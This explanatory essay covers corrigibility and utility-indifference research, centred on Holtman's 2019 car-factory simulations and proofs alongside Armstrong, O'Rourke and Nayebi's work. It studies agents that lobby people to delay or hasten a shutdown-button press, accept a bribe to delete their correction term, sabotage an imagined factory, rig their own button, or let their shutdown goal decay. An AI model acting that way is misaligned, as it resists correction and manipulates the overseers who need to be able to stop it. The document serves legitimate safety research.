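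Theorem 17 states that the agent's policy is optimal for R up to step t and optimal for R′ afterwards. The second half is simple. Once the agent has received C, nothing it does can alter the payment, and only R′ is left to earn. For the first half, add up everything that the agent expects before the change:

R up to step t + R′ afterwards + V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

The expected R′ and the last term cancel, leaving the R earned so far plus the best R that could follow, which is the value of pursuing R to the end. The agent maximises this sum by doing exactly what a permanent R maximiser would do, so it still acts as if the change would never come, like the agent in the orchard.

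### The wristband robot again

In the concert example, the first reward is the assessment reward, which penalises mistakes and requests for ID, and the second is the drink reward. The change comes after any human check and before the robot decides whether to serve a drink. By then the robot can't gain or lose any more assessment reward, so the first term of C is 0. The second term is 1 if the guest has a wristband, because the robot will serve them and earn a point, and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore loses a point for each guest with a wristband and earns it back by serving the drink, so it gains nothing from an extra wristband.

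| Plan for each guest | Expected total without C | Expected total with C |
|---|---|---|
| Go by looks | 149/300 | −1/300 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 99/100 | −1/200 |
| Ask for ID | −1/2 | −1 |

Without the correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband. With it, the robot decides who gets one by how guests look, as it did when it had only the assessment reward. It then serves exactly the guests who have wristbands, because the deduction has already happened and serving them is the only way to make up for it. Unlike the two counterfactual methods, this one doesn't need a default policy or a rare event hidden from the robot. If a human puts a wristband on a guest or takes one away, the robot still serves guests according to who has one.

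### From a fixed time to a button

The corrective reward is much like the correction term of the 2015 corrigibility paper, but it doesn't average over the cases in which nobody presses the button. The agent with the mechanical arm exploited that average. C is instead calculated from the history that has actually occurred, so if the agent's work has gone badly by the time of the change, V*(R, h) and C are both low, however well things might have gone in other histories.

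Part of the difference comes from the size of the 2015 model, which has only one observation. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that a longer model would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Armstrong's 2015 formula is an intermediate case. It conditions on an event, but that event is the failure of a chance device, which the agent cannot cause by pressing or protecting a button.

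Theorem 17 applies to a change whose time is fixed in advance, so it does not by itself cover a button. The agent cannot bring the change forward or put it off, so the theorem does not show whether the agent would want to. With a button, the agent would have to receive the corrective reward at the step when someone presses it, calculated on the history up to that step. Holtman's 2019 agent works this way.

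Much of the proof then carries over. Suppose the agent expects 10 more points of R if nobody presses the button. If someone does press it, the first term of C adds 10 points and the second cancels whatever the agent expects from R′, so it expects 10 points either way. If the R it expects later changes to 6 or 14, the first term changes to match.

But this works only if pressing the button doesn't change how much R the agent can expect. Suppose the operators have to halt an assembly line to reach the button, and the agent loses 3 points of R as a result. For the history h that includes the press, V*(R, h) is then 7, so the agent is better off keeping the operators away. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which concerns agents that learn what a person wants, describes a similar gap. In what it calls a very naive version of indifference, the reward for shutting down equals the reward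 the agent expects once it has reached the button. The agent may still have a reason to go around the button, or to turn itself into an agent without one. In one example, a slight penalty for avoiding the button is enough for the agent to accept shutdown. In a less favourable example, no action by the human can achieve a positive expected reward.

The alternative suggested there is to give the agent the points it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which would make up for the 3 it lost. But if "avoided shutdown" means an average over cases in which the agent keeps running, the agent can again improve the average by choosing the cases. A designer instead needs a world model that can compare the actual history with the same history minus the press. Even then, the compensation wouldn't cancel a reason in R itself to press or disable the button, as Holtman notes about his own correction.

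### An agent that would not miss its correction

The cancellation that makes the agent indifferent to the change also makes it indifferent to the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the agent loses nothing by deleting C. Suppose the agent expects 10 from R and would later earn 8 under R′. Its total is 10 + 8 − 8 = 10. If, before the change, it hands control to a machine that will pursue R forever and earn nothing under R′, its total is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. Armstrong says in a version of the paper he wrote alone that the agent would be fine with deleting itself entirely in this way. His 2015 paper makes the same point about hardware. An indifferent AI has no incentive to disable its off button, but it may take the button apart if it needs raw materials, so people have to combine indifference with more active measures.

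The remedy is to subtract slightly less than the full second term, where ε is a small positive number:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) × V(R′, π, h)

The agent now keeps a fraction ε of what it expects to earn under R′. With ε = 0.01, the agent in the example expects 10.08 if it stays intact and 10 if it hands over control, so it prefers to stay intact. But if handing over control also saved 0.1 points of R in upkeep, that option would be worth 10.1 and the agent would take it. Raising ε to 0.02 would prevent this, since staying intact would then be worth 10.16.

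A larger ε protects the correction better but disturbs the agent's behaviour before the change, because the agent will now sacrifice some R to improve its prospects under R′. Armstrong shows that for any given pair of rewards, a small enough ε leaves the agent's earlier behaviour optimal for R, but no fixed ε does this for every pair. In his example, one action earns ε/2 under R and another earns 1 under R′. The agent values the second at ε and chooses it, while a pure R maximiser would choose the first. A designer therefore has to know something about the size of both rewards to choose ε. This weakens one of the main attractions of indifference, that people can apply it to a reward they don't fully understand.

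The remedy causes more trouble if a button triggers the change. With ε = 0.01, the agent in the example would get 0.08 points more from a press than from carrying on, so it would have a small incentive to cause one, contrary to desideratum 3. If it expected a negative total under R′, it would have an incentive to prevent the press. Neither incentive arises if the time of the change is fixed. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the later corrigibility transformation, also breaks a tie with a bonus for accepting updates.

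Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim to have made an agent corrigible. They hope later research will move from indifference to an agent that actively helps people guide it towards better rewards. They also do not work out whether the sub-agents an indifferent agent builds would obey a shutdown command.

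## How did Koen Holtman build a corrigible agent in 2019?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward works for a change whose time nobody can alter. Koen Holtman extended it to a button that people may press at any time, even if the agent can influence when they do. In the forum post announcing his paper, Holtman mentioned a PhD in software design and past work as an experimental physicist, a negotiator of technical standards, an internet privacy advocate and a systems architect in an industrial research lab. He had quit his day job and was living on his savings during what he called a sabbatical. AI safety appealed to him because it seemed to have open problems suited to the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. According to the Data Skeptic podcast episode *AGI Can Be Safe*, he had been an independent safety researcher since May 2019. The paper, his first in the field, came out that August.

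Holtman developed a simulator, a mathematical model and a set of proofs together, letting the results of each guide the others. The simulator runs a toy world containing an agent that he calls superintelligent, meaning that it maximises its reward perfectly in that world. Such an agent is easier to program than it sounds because it doesn't learn anything. It predicts the future by running a copy of the world's physics, then picks the best action. All the runs in the paper together take less than two seconds on one processor core. An earlier collection of test worlds by Jan Leike and colleagues used agents that learn, with varying success. If one of those agents resists a stop button, the cause may be poor learning, whereas any resistance from Holtman's agent must come from its reward.

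### The car factory

The agent runs a car factory. In each time step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars or do nothing. People at first prefer petrol cars, which are cheaper because they don't need a big battery. Over time people discover the disadvantages of petrol cars, and after much deliberation they press a button to tell the agent to stop making them.

A petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the button press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can therefore earn at most 20 points per step before the press, from petrol cars, and 10 afterwards, from electric ones. The factory keeps running after the press, so the "shutdown goal" R_S is the reward that applies from then on. Holtman suggests thinking of the press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and of the points as profit margins.

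If the agent doesn't lobby people, they press the button at the end of step 6. But it can choose to build only 9 petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one such action moves the press. This single number represents how clever the agent is, how many loopholes remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions can resist it.

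The table shows what the agent does over 25 steps if its reward contains no correction. Each p is a step spent building petrol cars, each e is a step spent building electric cars, and each > is a step spent lobbying for delay. The # marks the button press.

| Lobbying power | Actions of the uncorrected agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 0.5 | `>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeee` |
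| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` |

With a lobbying power of 0.2, the agent lobbies once, at the last moment. It makes one fewer petrol car and loses 2 points, but the button press now comes at the end of step 7, and the agent earns 20 points in that step instead of 10. With a power of 0.5, it takes two lobbying actions to gain one step, so the agent starts immediately and delays the press until the end of step 12. With a power of 1.0, every lobbying action gains a full step, so the agent can wait until step 6 and then put off the press until the run is over. With a power of 2 or more, people never press the button.

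Holtman's simulations discount future rewards by 10% per step. With this discount, lobbying with a power of 1.0 raises the value of the whole run from about 140 points to about 175. The agent obeys the button whenever people press it, as desideratum 1 requires, but it fails desideratum 2 because it has an incentive to prevent them from pressing it.

The designers could adjust the numbers by hand. If electric cars earn 2 points each after the press, the agent can make 20 points per step either way, and it stops lobbying. At 1.5 points it still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. The designers therefore have to find the exact value before they start the agent, as they did with the fixed shutdown payoff in the 2015 paper. They also can't leave the choice to the people who press the button, because the agent would then have a reason to lobby them about it. Holtman therefore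 follows Armstrong in letting the agent calculate the compensation itself when someone presses the button.

### A reward function the world can change

Holtman's main change to the 2015 model was to put the reward function inside the modelled world. In the 2015 model it lies outside, where nothing can damage or replace it. Holtman calls such a function Platonic. An agent won't do anything to protect a Platonic reward function, however intelligent the agent is, because nothing can threaten it. Soares and colleagues had found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and Holtman attributes part of this finding to their model. He is right to attribute only part of it, because their example of construction machinery without halt code doesn't depend on whether the agent can lose its reward function, although a study of whether the agent would protect that function does.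 The agent neglects those machines because the correction term cancels the loss they cause after the shutdown button is pressed.

In Holtman's model, a state of the world, written rx, has two parts. The r is the reward function currently stored in the agent's computer, and x is everything else, including a record of the past. An action can change both. If the agent takes action a in state rx, the next state is sy with probability p(rx, a, sy), where the reward function s may differ from r. The function p covers people and institutions as well as machines, so the model makes no basic distinction between sending a digital command to a robot arm and sending a message to a person.

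The value of a state then depends on two reward functions:

V(r_c, rx) = Σ p(rx, π*(rx), sy) × (r_c(rx, sy) + γ V(r_c, sy))

The sum runs over all possible next states sy. The function r, stored in the agent, determines its action π*(rx), and r_c determines how many points that action scores. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in the simulations. When the agent chooses an action, it uses its present reward function as r_c for the whole of the future, even though it predicts that it would pursue different goals if its reward function were changed.

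Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues had called this kind of agent "realistic" in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They contrasted it with a hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, and so has a reason to give itself one that is easy to satisfy. They also described an ignorant agent, which uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if it could never modify itself.

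Holtman shows the effect of realistic judgement in the factory by giving the agent, at step 3, an action that rewrites the value of an electric car in its normal goal without slowing production. If the new value is 1.5 points, the agent is indifferent to the change because it would go on building petrol cars, which are still worth more. If the new value is 2.5, the altered agent would switch to electric cars, which earn only 10 points per step instead of 20 by the present function, so the agent leaves its reward function alone. Nobody has to program this caution separately, because it follows from how the agent calculates value. A large enough gain by the present function can still outweigh it.

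Holtman moves only the reward function into the world. The machinery that makes the agent's predictions and searches for the best action stays outside, where nothing can go wrong with it. He notes that one could move some of this machinery inside too and attempt the same kind of proof.

### The correction term

Before the press, the full reward function R gives the agent R′_N, which is the normal reward R_N plus an optional extra term. In the step just after the press, it gives R_S plus a correction, and in every later step it gives R_S alone. The optional term is zero in the lobbying runs, but Holtman later uses it for a penalty, g_c, that gives the agent a reason to maintain the equipment it will need after a press.

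He tried several corrections in the simulator and settled on this one:

f_c(rx) = V_N − V_S, where V_N = V(R′_N, R′_N x) and V_S = V(R_S, R_S x)

To compute the first half, V_N, the agent takes the world x as it is at the press, supposes that its stored reward function is R′_N, and calculates how many points it would earn under that function. It computes the second half, V_S, in the same way with R_S. The two halves are a bonus and a penalty, as in the corrective reward of Armstrong and O'Rourke, but the agent applies them at whatever time the press comes.

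Suppose people press the button after step 6, with 19 steps to go. With discounting, petrol cars at 20 points per step would have been worth about 173 points over those steps, and electric cars at 10 points per step are worth about 86.5. The correction is the difference, which is also about 86.5 points. The agent collects it and then earns 86.5 from electric cars, for a total of 173, just as if petrol production had continued. The totals match in this way whenever people press the button, so the whole run is worth about 185.6 points regardless of the timing, and every lobbying action only reduces this by the value of one petrol car.

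Holtman ran the corrected agent with lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0. In all five runs it built petrol cars for six steps, did no lobbying in either direction, and switched to electric cars after the button press. It needed no further incentive to switch, because each petrol car would then have lost it 2 points.

These runs show only that the correction works in one small world where the agent knows exactly when the press will come. Holtman also proved a more general result, which holds under certain conditions on the agent and its world. In the first version of the paper, rounding errors in the simulator made the press arrive one step late in a few runs. Holtman fixed this for the second version in April 2020. He also thought it would be valuable to have the simulator and its scenarios rewritten from scratch, as an independent check.

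The corrected agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the button press, but this prediction affects what the agent does only in some unusual cases. Holtman uses a shorthand similar to saying that the agent believes nobody will ever press the button, but he warns that it isn't quite accurate.

Holtman pointed out a consequence of this in the discussion under his announcement. An agent that noticed people might be planning to press the button, and wanted to stop them, would benefit from finding out what values or emotions lay behind the plan. The corrected agent has no such incentive, so on this subject it is in a sense a "non-learner", unless its normal goal gives it another reason to investigate. Holtman called the property he was after "button-corrigibility". He distinguished it from the corrigibility that other researchers hoped to get from an agent that keeps learning what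 people prefer, and he regarded the two as complementary layers of safety. Button-corrigibility gives people time to notice that the agent is doing something unwanted, argue about it and decide to correct it, because the agent is indifferent to how long they take.

The correction doesn't improve the agent's normal goal. The agent would accept a bet that either quadruples car production or ends it if its chance of winning is above 25%. Most factory owners would refuse, because they also care about predictable output. Holtman thought one could build an agent that values predictability and prove it corrigible too.

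### The 2015 correction in the same factory

Holtman also put the correction term from the 2015 paper into his factory, mainly to test the simulator. If the simulator reproduced failures that Soares and colleagues had predicted, he could have more confidence in it. Their model has only one action before the press, so in a run with many steps he took "the first action" to mean the last action before the press.

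The bonus half of the 2015 term is the normal utility that the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. In the factory, this condition often has a probability of zero. At step 6, for example, an agent that isn't lobbying is certain that the press is about to happen. Averaging over the cases in which it doesn't happen would require dividing by their total probability, which is zero, so the bonus is undefined.

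The simulator needs a number to continue, and Holtman somewhat arbitrarily chose 0. The agent then lobbied for delay at all five lobbying powers. At a power of 0.2, it lobbied for several steps, while the uncorrected agent had lobbied once. This makes sense because setting the bonus to zero leaves the penalty half of the term in place, so a press is worse for the agent than it would be with no correction at all. Holtman points out that no other constant would have produced the right balance either.

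This result doesn't contradict the 2015 theorems, which assume that the button might or might not be pressed. But it shows that their formula isn't suitable for an agent that can predict people well, which a highly capable agent might often be able to do.

Holtman next removed both conditions from the term, leaving the expected normal utility minus the expected shutdown utility, given the last action. This agent did not lobby at powers of 0.2 or 0.5. At higher powers it lobbied for an earlier press. The press came after step 4 at a power of 1.0, after step 2 at 2.0 and after step 1 at 5.0.

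This happens because the formula goes back one step and counts the last action again. Suppose that in this step the agent built 9 petrol cars while lobbying. They are worth 18 points under the normal goal and −18 under the shutdown goal. Subtracting the second from the first gives the agent an unintended bonus of 36 points when the button is pressed. Because later points are discounted, getting the bonus one step sooner is worth roughly 3.6 points, while a step of lobbying loses the agent 2. At a lobbying power of 1.0, the agent therefore lobbies. At 0.5 it would need two steps of lobbying, which would lose it about 4 points, so it doesn't. The term f_c avoids the bonus because both of its halves start from the state of the world when the button is pressed.

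Holtman also recreated the mechanical arm from the 2015 coin example. At step 3, with lobbying disabled, the agent can build the arm for free and then gamble. If it wins, it builds 20 cars in that step instead of the usual 10. If it loses, it builds none and the arm presses the button. With the 2015 term, the agent gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7, as Soares and colleagues had predicted. Holtman's corrected agent refused at 0.3 and 0.4, where the gamble yields an average of only 6 or 8 cars. It was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled at 0.6 and 0.7, because it considers the odds and ignores the arm's effect on the button.

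### Investing as if the press would never come

Like Armstrong's orchard agent, the corrected agent plans as if it could pursue its normal goal until the end of the run. In a factory, this leads to bad investments.

In one set of 15-step runs, the agent can stop production during step 3 to improve the line so that it can build more electric cars per step. Doubling the number from 10 to 20 would be a good investment, because the agent would lose 20 points during the interruption but gain 10 extra points in each of the nine steps after the press, together worth about 40 points at step 3. The corrected agent doesn't make this improvement, because the second half of f_c cancels everything it could gain after the press, and before the press 20 electric cars are worth no more than 10 petrol cars. It does invest if the improved line can build 25 electric cars per step, but only because these are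 worth more than the petrol cars even under the normal goal. It then starts building them immediately.

The opposite mistake occurs when the agent can give up one step to install better equipment, which builds 20 petrol cars per step. If the opportunity comes at step 3, the agent takes it and uses the equipment for three steps before the button press; if it comes at step 5, the agent uses the equipment for one step.

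Holtman describes the first half of f_c as creating a virtual universe in which petrol production continues, and the agent invests for that universe. In the run where the opportunity comes at step 6, the agent builds no cars while it installs the new equipment. People press the button at the end of that step, so the agent never uses the equipment. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety, because an agent that planned efficiently for the button press would also have a reason to lobby.

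## What did Holtman prove, and under what assumptions?

The factory runs show what one agent does in one small world, but Holtman claimed that his corrected agent meets all five desiderata in a large class of worlds. He also claimed that it meets a sixth, which he added himself and which requires the agent to maintain the sensors and equipment it will need for its shutdown behaviour. He proved some of this, tested some of it in simulation and argued informally for the rest.

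| Requirement | Holtman's support for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Proof |
| 2 and 3. Don't prevent or cause a press | Simulations in which the agent doesn't lobby; for tampering with the button itself, an argument that designers can make this expensive |
| 4. Build only machines that obey shutdown | Proof that the agent has a reason to protect its own shutdown goal; for separate machines, a simulated example and an argument |
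| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proof |
| 6. Maintain what shutdown will need | A simulated example |

The proofs for desiderata 1 and 5 compare agents that live in the same world and differ only in the reward function stored in their computer. One agent holds the full function R, a second only the normal goal R′_N, and a third only the shutdown goal R_S. As before, rx is a world x whose agent holds the function r, and π(rx) is the action that this agent takes. Holtman proved that

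- π(Rx) = π(R_S x) in every world where people have pressed the button, and
- π(Rx) = π(R′_N x) in every world where they have not.

The match is exact. (If R′_N includes the optional penalty, the agent departs slightly from desideratum 5. Holtman counts this as a permitted exception.)

### The three constraints

Constraint C1 concerns the agent's hold on its reward function. Holtman writes dntu(x), for "do not touch the utility", for the set of actions in world x after which the stored function is certain to be the same as before, whichever function that is. C1 requires that

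π(rx) ∈ dntu(x) for every x, and for r = R, R′_N and R_S.

For C1 to hold, the agent's best action must keep its function intact, and it isn't enough that such an action is available. Holtman built in a rule that makes the agent choose a safe action when it ties with an unsafe one, but C1 fails if altering the function yields more utility.

C1 also rules out an obvious way to correct the agent, installing a new reward function after the button is pressed. In the theorems, the agent's goals change only through the button, which switches it to R_S, a reward function the designers wrote before they started the agent. Holtman says the real open design problem is writing an R_S that makes the agent quickly accept authorised updates.

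C2 requires that a reward function give the same score whichever function the agent happens to hold:

R_X(r₁x, r₁y) = R_X(r₂x, r₂y)

Here R_X, r₁ and r₂ can each be any of the three functions. A reward that gave the agent a bonus for holding R_S would violate C2, and a designer can avoid writing one.

C3 makes the same demand of physics:

p(r₁x, a, r₁y) = p(r₂x, a, r₂y)

Again, r₁ and r₂ can each be any of the three functions. The people and machines around the agent may respond to what it does, but not to what is in its memory. An inspector who read the memory and gave better parts to machines that held R_S would break C3. Holtman thought that engineers could meet this constraint closely enough for practical purposes.

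The model also assumes that the sensors that count cars and detect the button press always work, that the discount factor never changes, and that nothing damages the planning machinery. Holtman leaves ways of fooling the sensors, such as using an object that only looks like a car, outside the paper's scope.

### Swapping one agent for another

In a world where people pressed the button some time ago, R gives exactly the same reward as R_S. The R agent's whole calculation can be written as a tree of possible futures, with a probability on every branch and a reward at every step. C1 means that the agent can plan as if R will stay in its memory. C3 lets us replace each probability with the one that an R_S agent would face, and C2 lets us do the same for each reward. The result is the R_S agent's calculation. Both agents break ties by the same fixed rule, so they take the same action.

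In the step just after the press, R equals R_S plus the correction. The correction depends only on the state of the world at the press, so it adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. The agent again does what an R_S agent would do, which completes the proof for desideratum 1.

The correction does change how much the press is worth to the agent, and the proof for desideratum 5 turns on this. If x is the world at the moment of the press, then

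V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + [V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)] = V(R′_N, R′_N x)

The first term is what the agent will earn from now on under the shutdown goal, and the bracket is the correction. In the factory, each was worth 86.5 points after step 6, so together they gave the 173 points that petrol cars would have earned.

Before the press, the R agent's tree has branches on which nobody has pressed the button yet, and there R gives the same reward as R′_N. Every other branch can be cut off at the press and replaced by its value at that moment. By the equation above, this is the value an R′_N agent would have assigned there, since a press makes no difference to its reward. The two trees are therefore identical, and so are the two agents' actions. The argument holds regardless of how likely the press is or who can influence it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem lacked this step because it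 covered only a change at a fixed time.

The result shows that the corrected agent treats the button as an agent pursuing only the normal goal, R′_N, would. If that agent would disable the button, the corrected agent will too, so desiderata 2 and 3 need arguments beyond this proof.

One step in the written proof is not fully rigorous. To simplify the agent's sums, Holtman drops every outcome in which the stored function changes, and says that C1 permits this. But an action that is certain to change the function then has an empty sum and scores 0, which is higher than the score of every safe action if those scores are all negative. This is easy to fix because C1 guarantees that the agent's best action is safe, so the proof can exclude unsafe actions from the comparison and the rest still holds.

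### Why the agent protects its shutdown goal

Soares and colleagues had found that their agent would give up nothing to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but Holtman's agent has a reason to preserve its shutdown goal. In one set of runs, it could use step 3 to change the value of a petrol car in R_S from −2 without losing any production. It was indifferent to a new value of 0.5, because after the press it would still have preferred electric cars at 1 point each. It refused new values of 1, 1.5 and 2, which could have led it to build petrol cars after the press.

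Holtman proved that this holds more generally. Let R_S^Δ be the damaged shutdown goal and R^Δ the full function that contains it. The agent decides whether to allow the damage while it still holds the intact R, and by that standard a later press is worth

V(R, R^Δ x) = V(R_S, R_S^Δ x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

The first term is what the agent will earn after the press, when it acts on the damaged goal but its earnings are measured by the intact one. The last term is what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would have earned. These two terms cancelled before, but now the first is smaller. Suppose the damage sets the value of a petrol car to 2. With 19 steps to go, the agent will build petrol cars for the rest of the run, which is worth about −173 points under R_S. The press is then worth −173 + 173 − 86.5 = −86.5 points to the agent, instead of 173.

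The 2015 correction subtracted the utility the agent expected after the press, including the effect of any damage, so the damage did not lower its total utility. Holtman's correction assumes an intact shutdown goal but uses the actual state of the rest of the world. If the agent lets its electric-car line fall apart, or builds a machine that won't stop, both terms fall by the same amount and the loss cancels, as it did in 2015. The proof therefore protects only the goal in the agent's own memory. Protecting equipment requires the extra penalty, and separate machines require a separate argument.

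The proof assumes that there is some chance people will press the button, that the damaged agent would itself satisfy versions of C1 to C3, and that the agent is choosing between two actions that differ only in the damage. It shows that the agent prefers an intact shutdown goal when all else is equal, but a small gain elsewhere can outweigh that preference. In the example, the agent loses about 260 points from the damage if people press the button. If the chance of a press is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.26 points, while a petrol car is worth 2, so the agent would let its shutdown goal decay rather than build one fewer car to preserve it.

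### The weasel and the cat

Holtman invented two animals to show what can happen without C1. The Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. No agent can be corrigible in a world with this weasel. The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent new petrol cars if it deletes its correction term.

With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. Without the correction, it then lobbied to delay the press.

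The agent judges the offer by its current utility function, under which the timing of the press doesn't matter but lost production does. After step 3 the press is three steps away, and each step of lobbying brings it only 0.4 steps closer, so the altered agent can lobby for seven steps. It builds one petrol car fewer in each of them, which loses about 9.4 points after discounting. An offer of four petrol cars, worth 8 points, doesn't cover that loss, but an offer of six, worth 12, does.

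So the agent gives up the correction in exchange for as many cars as its altered self will waste, and puts no value on people's ability to correct it. A more persuasive agent can require a smaller bribe. With a lobbying power of 5, the altered agent would need to lobby only twice in the rest of a 15-step run, so a bribe of two cars would be enough.

The agent also foresees the cat. In a run with six cars on offer and a lobbying power of 1.5, it lobbied for an earlier press during the first two steps. People then pressed the button at the end of step 3, just as the agent took the bribe, so the altered agent had no time to waste cars on lobbying. Holtman found it very encouraging that an agent that expects to lose its reward function tries to leave its successor in a good position by the original standard. In this run, though, the agent did so by manipulating people while it still had its correction.

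Holtman then subtracted 10,000 points whenever the stored function changed. The agent now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. At 2 points each, 5,000 cars offset the penalty, and the rest of the threshold is the same as before. The designer can make the penalty as large as they like, but with a very large one the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its memory from giant meteorites. It would also be easy to extort. Holtman imagines an attacker who threatens to modify the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars. Two petrol cars are worth 4 points, so with a penalty of 10,000 the agent should hand them over if this lowers the risk of modification by more than 1 in 2,500.

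No real computer meets C1 exactly, because there is always some chance that a fault will corrupt its memory. The theorems don't show how far the agent's behaviour would drift if that chance were one in a million. Holtman suggested proving a weaker result, such as that two agents act alike until one fails to protect its function, but he didn't find a way to do this. He also left open how to make an agent fail gracefully under attack. One of his ideas was to reward the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its reward function.

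### Sabotage in an imagined factory

Holtman couldn't finish the proof without C3, which looks like a technicality, so he asked whether an agent might gain by making it false.

The agent can build a device that reads its memory and slows electric-car production if it finds R_S there. After a real press the memory contains R, so the device does nothing. But to calculate its correction, the agent has to imagine an agent that holds R_S, and the device goes off in that imagined factory. The correction then subtracts too little. If the device would halve production, then with 19 steps to go the agent actually earns 86.5 points from electric cars, adds the usual 173 and subtracts only about 43. The press is worth roughly 216 points to it instead of 173.

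Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage. In his simulations, the agent stopped production for a step to build the device. Depending on its lobbying power, it also lobbied before that step, after it, or both, to get the button pressed earlier and collect the extra points sooner. People pressed the button after step 5 instead of step 6 when the lobbying power was 0.6, and after step 3 when it was 1.5.

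Holtman's first remedy was to hide the memory behind shielding and noise generators, with a penalty for anything that came near them. This could still fail if the agent had a mistaken theory of physics. The agent might build a detector that could never work, and its correction would still be too large, because it only has to predict that the sabotage will succeed.

The better remedy changes what the agent imagines:

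f_cT(rx) = V^TN(R′_N, rx) − V^TS(R_S, rx)

In both halves, the imagined agent keeps the real agent's function R in its memory. The rules TN and TS make the imagined agent's planner treat R as if it were R′_N or R_S. The device now finds R in the imagined factory too, so it does not react.

With this term, Holtman no longer needed C2 or C3, only a new version of C1, under which the real agent and both imagined ones always choose actions that leave R alone. He wrote out the proof for the period after the press and omitted the part for the period before it, which he described as similar to the earlier proof. The result supports his view that C2 and C3 came mostly from his model and notation. He thought some version of C1 was unavoidable.

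Rubi Hudson's later proof in *Corrigibility Transformation* uses close variants of C2 and C3. It covers goals that place no value on which goal the agent holds, and its proof that the agent's performance doesn't suffer assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. Citing Holtman's 2020 work, Hudson also objects that Holtman's correction has a problem similar to one in Orseau and Armstrong's method, which works only if the modelled world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The objection doesn't fit the 2019 model, where the button and the stored reward function are both part of the world and only the planning machinery is outside it.

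### Checking an agent after an attack

If an attacker alters an agent's reward function, inspecting the agent may not reveal whether it is safe. Nayebi (2025) proved in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no program can determine this for every possible agent and environment.

The proof shows that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it is corrigible. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its off switch if P ever stops. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P stops, so a perfect corrigibility checker would solve the halting problem.

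This result doesn't undermine Holtman's theorems, which concern one particular design. Even if a general checker is impossible, people can prove things about particular agents, just as they can easily see that many particular programs will stop. But the result does make C1 more important, because if the agent loses its reward function to an attacker, the proofs no longer apply and no universal test can replace them.

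Nayebi argues that a fast randomised test can decide whether an agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps, but the proof doesn't quite establish this. It defines an agent as safe if its probability of misbehaving in that period is zero. However, the test runs many simulations, adds noise to the results for privacy, and passes the agent if the average is below one quarter. An agent that disabled its off switch in one run out of a hundred would almost certainly pass.

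Nayebi's own corrigible agent also depends on keeping its values intact. It has five separate scores for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, weighted so that the earlier ones take priority. Nayebi assumes that the designers hard-wire these scores into the agent and that every agent it creates inherits them. In a version published in 2026, Nayebi adds a measure, similar to Holtman's penalty of 10,000 points, that discourages the agent from changing its values.

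Nayebi also proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five desiderata in every world of a certain kind, but this doesn't rule out Holtman's design. In these worlds, being switched off earns 0 forever, and the agent can rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice as large as any real one. Neither feature gives Holtman's agent the incentive the proof requires. Its correction compensates it for the switch-off, and it judges rewiring by its current reward function, so the larger reward it would receive afterwards gives it no reason to rewire itself.

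## Do the refined agents still try to control the stop button?

The 2015 agent built a mechanical arm to press its own button whenever a coin landed tails, because its correction term then scored a fair gamble as a certain win. Armstrong, O'Rourke and Holtman later tied the correction to the state of the world when the button is pressed, which removes this reason to control the button. But that doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the button alone, as desiderata 2 and 3 require. Holtman's proof shows only that his agent treats the button the way an agent with only the normal goal would.

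### The coin and the arm again

Suppose the agent calculates its correction after the coin has landed. If it only watches, it gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 5. If it builds the arm, it still gets 10 on heads. On tails the arm presses the button, and the correction pays the agent what it could still have earned under the normal goal. The coin already shows tails, so this is 0:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

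The result is the same if the agent can't see the coin, because it knows that the arm presses the button only on tails.

The repair also works in the opposite case, where someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads. The 2015 agent would remove the arm, because with the arm in place the button stays unpressed only on tails. The repaired agent gets its 10 points as compensation when the arm presses the button, so it has no reason to interfere.

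| Situation | Average score with the 2015 correction | Average score with a correction calculated after the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| No arm | 5 | 5 |
| Arm presses the button on tails | 10 | 5 |
| Arm presses the button on heads | 0 | 5 |

The agent now expects the same score whether it builds the arm or just watches, so any small difference in points decides what it does. If building the arm loses the agent 0.01 points, it expects 4.99 points from building and 5 from watching, so it watches. If instead it could also use the arm to stack boxes and earn an extra 0.01 points, it would build the arm.

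In Holtman's gambling runs, building the arm required no resources and came with a bet that could double one step's car production. Unlike the 2015 design, his agent based its choice on its chance of winning, but it still might build the arm when that chance was 0.5 or more. Holtman counts this as a failure to meet desideratum 3.

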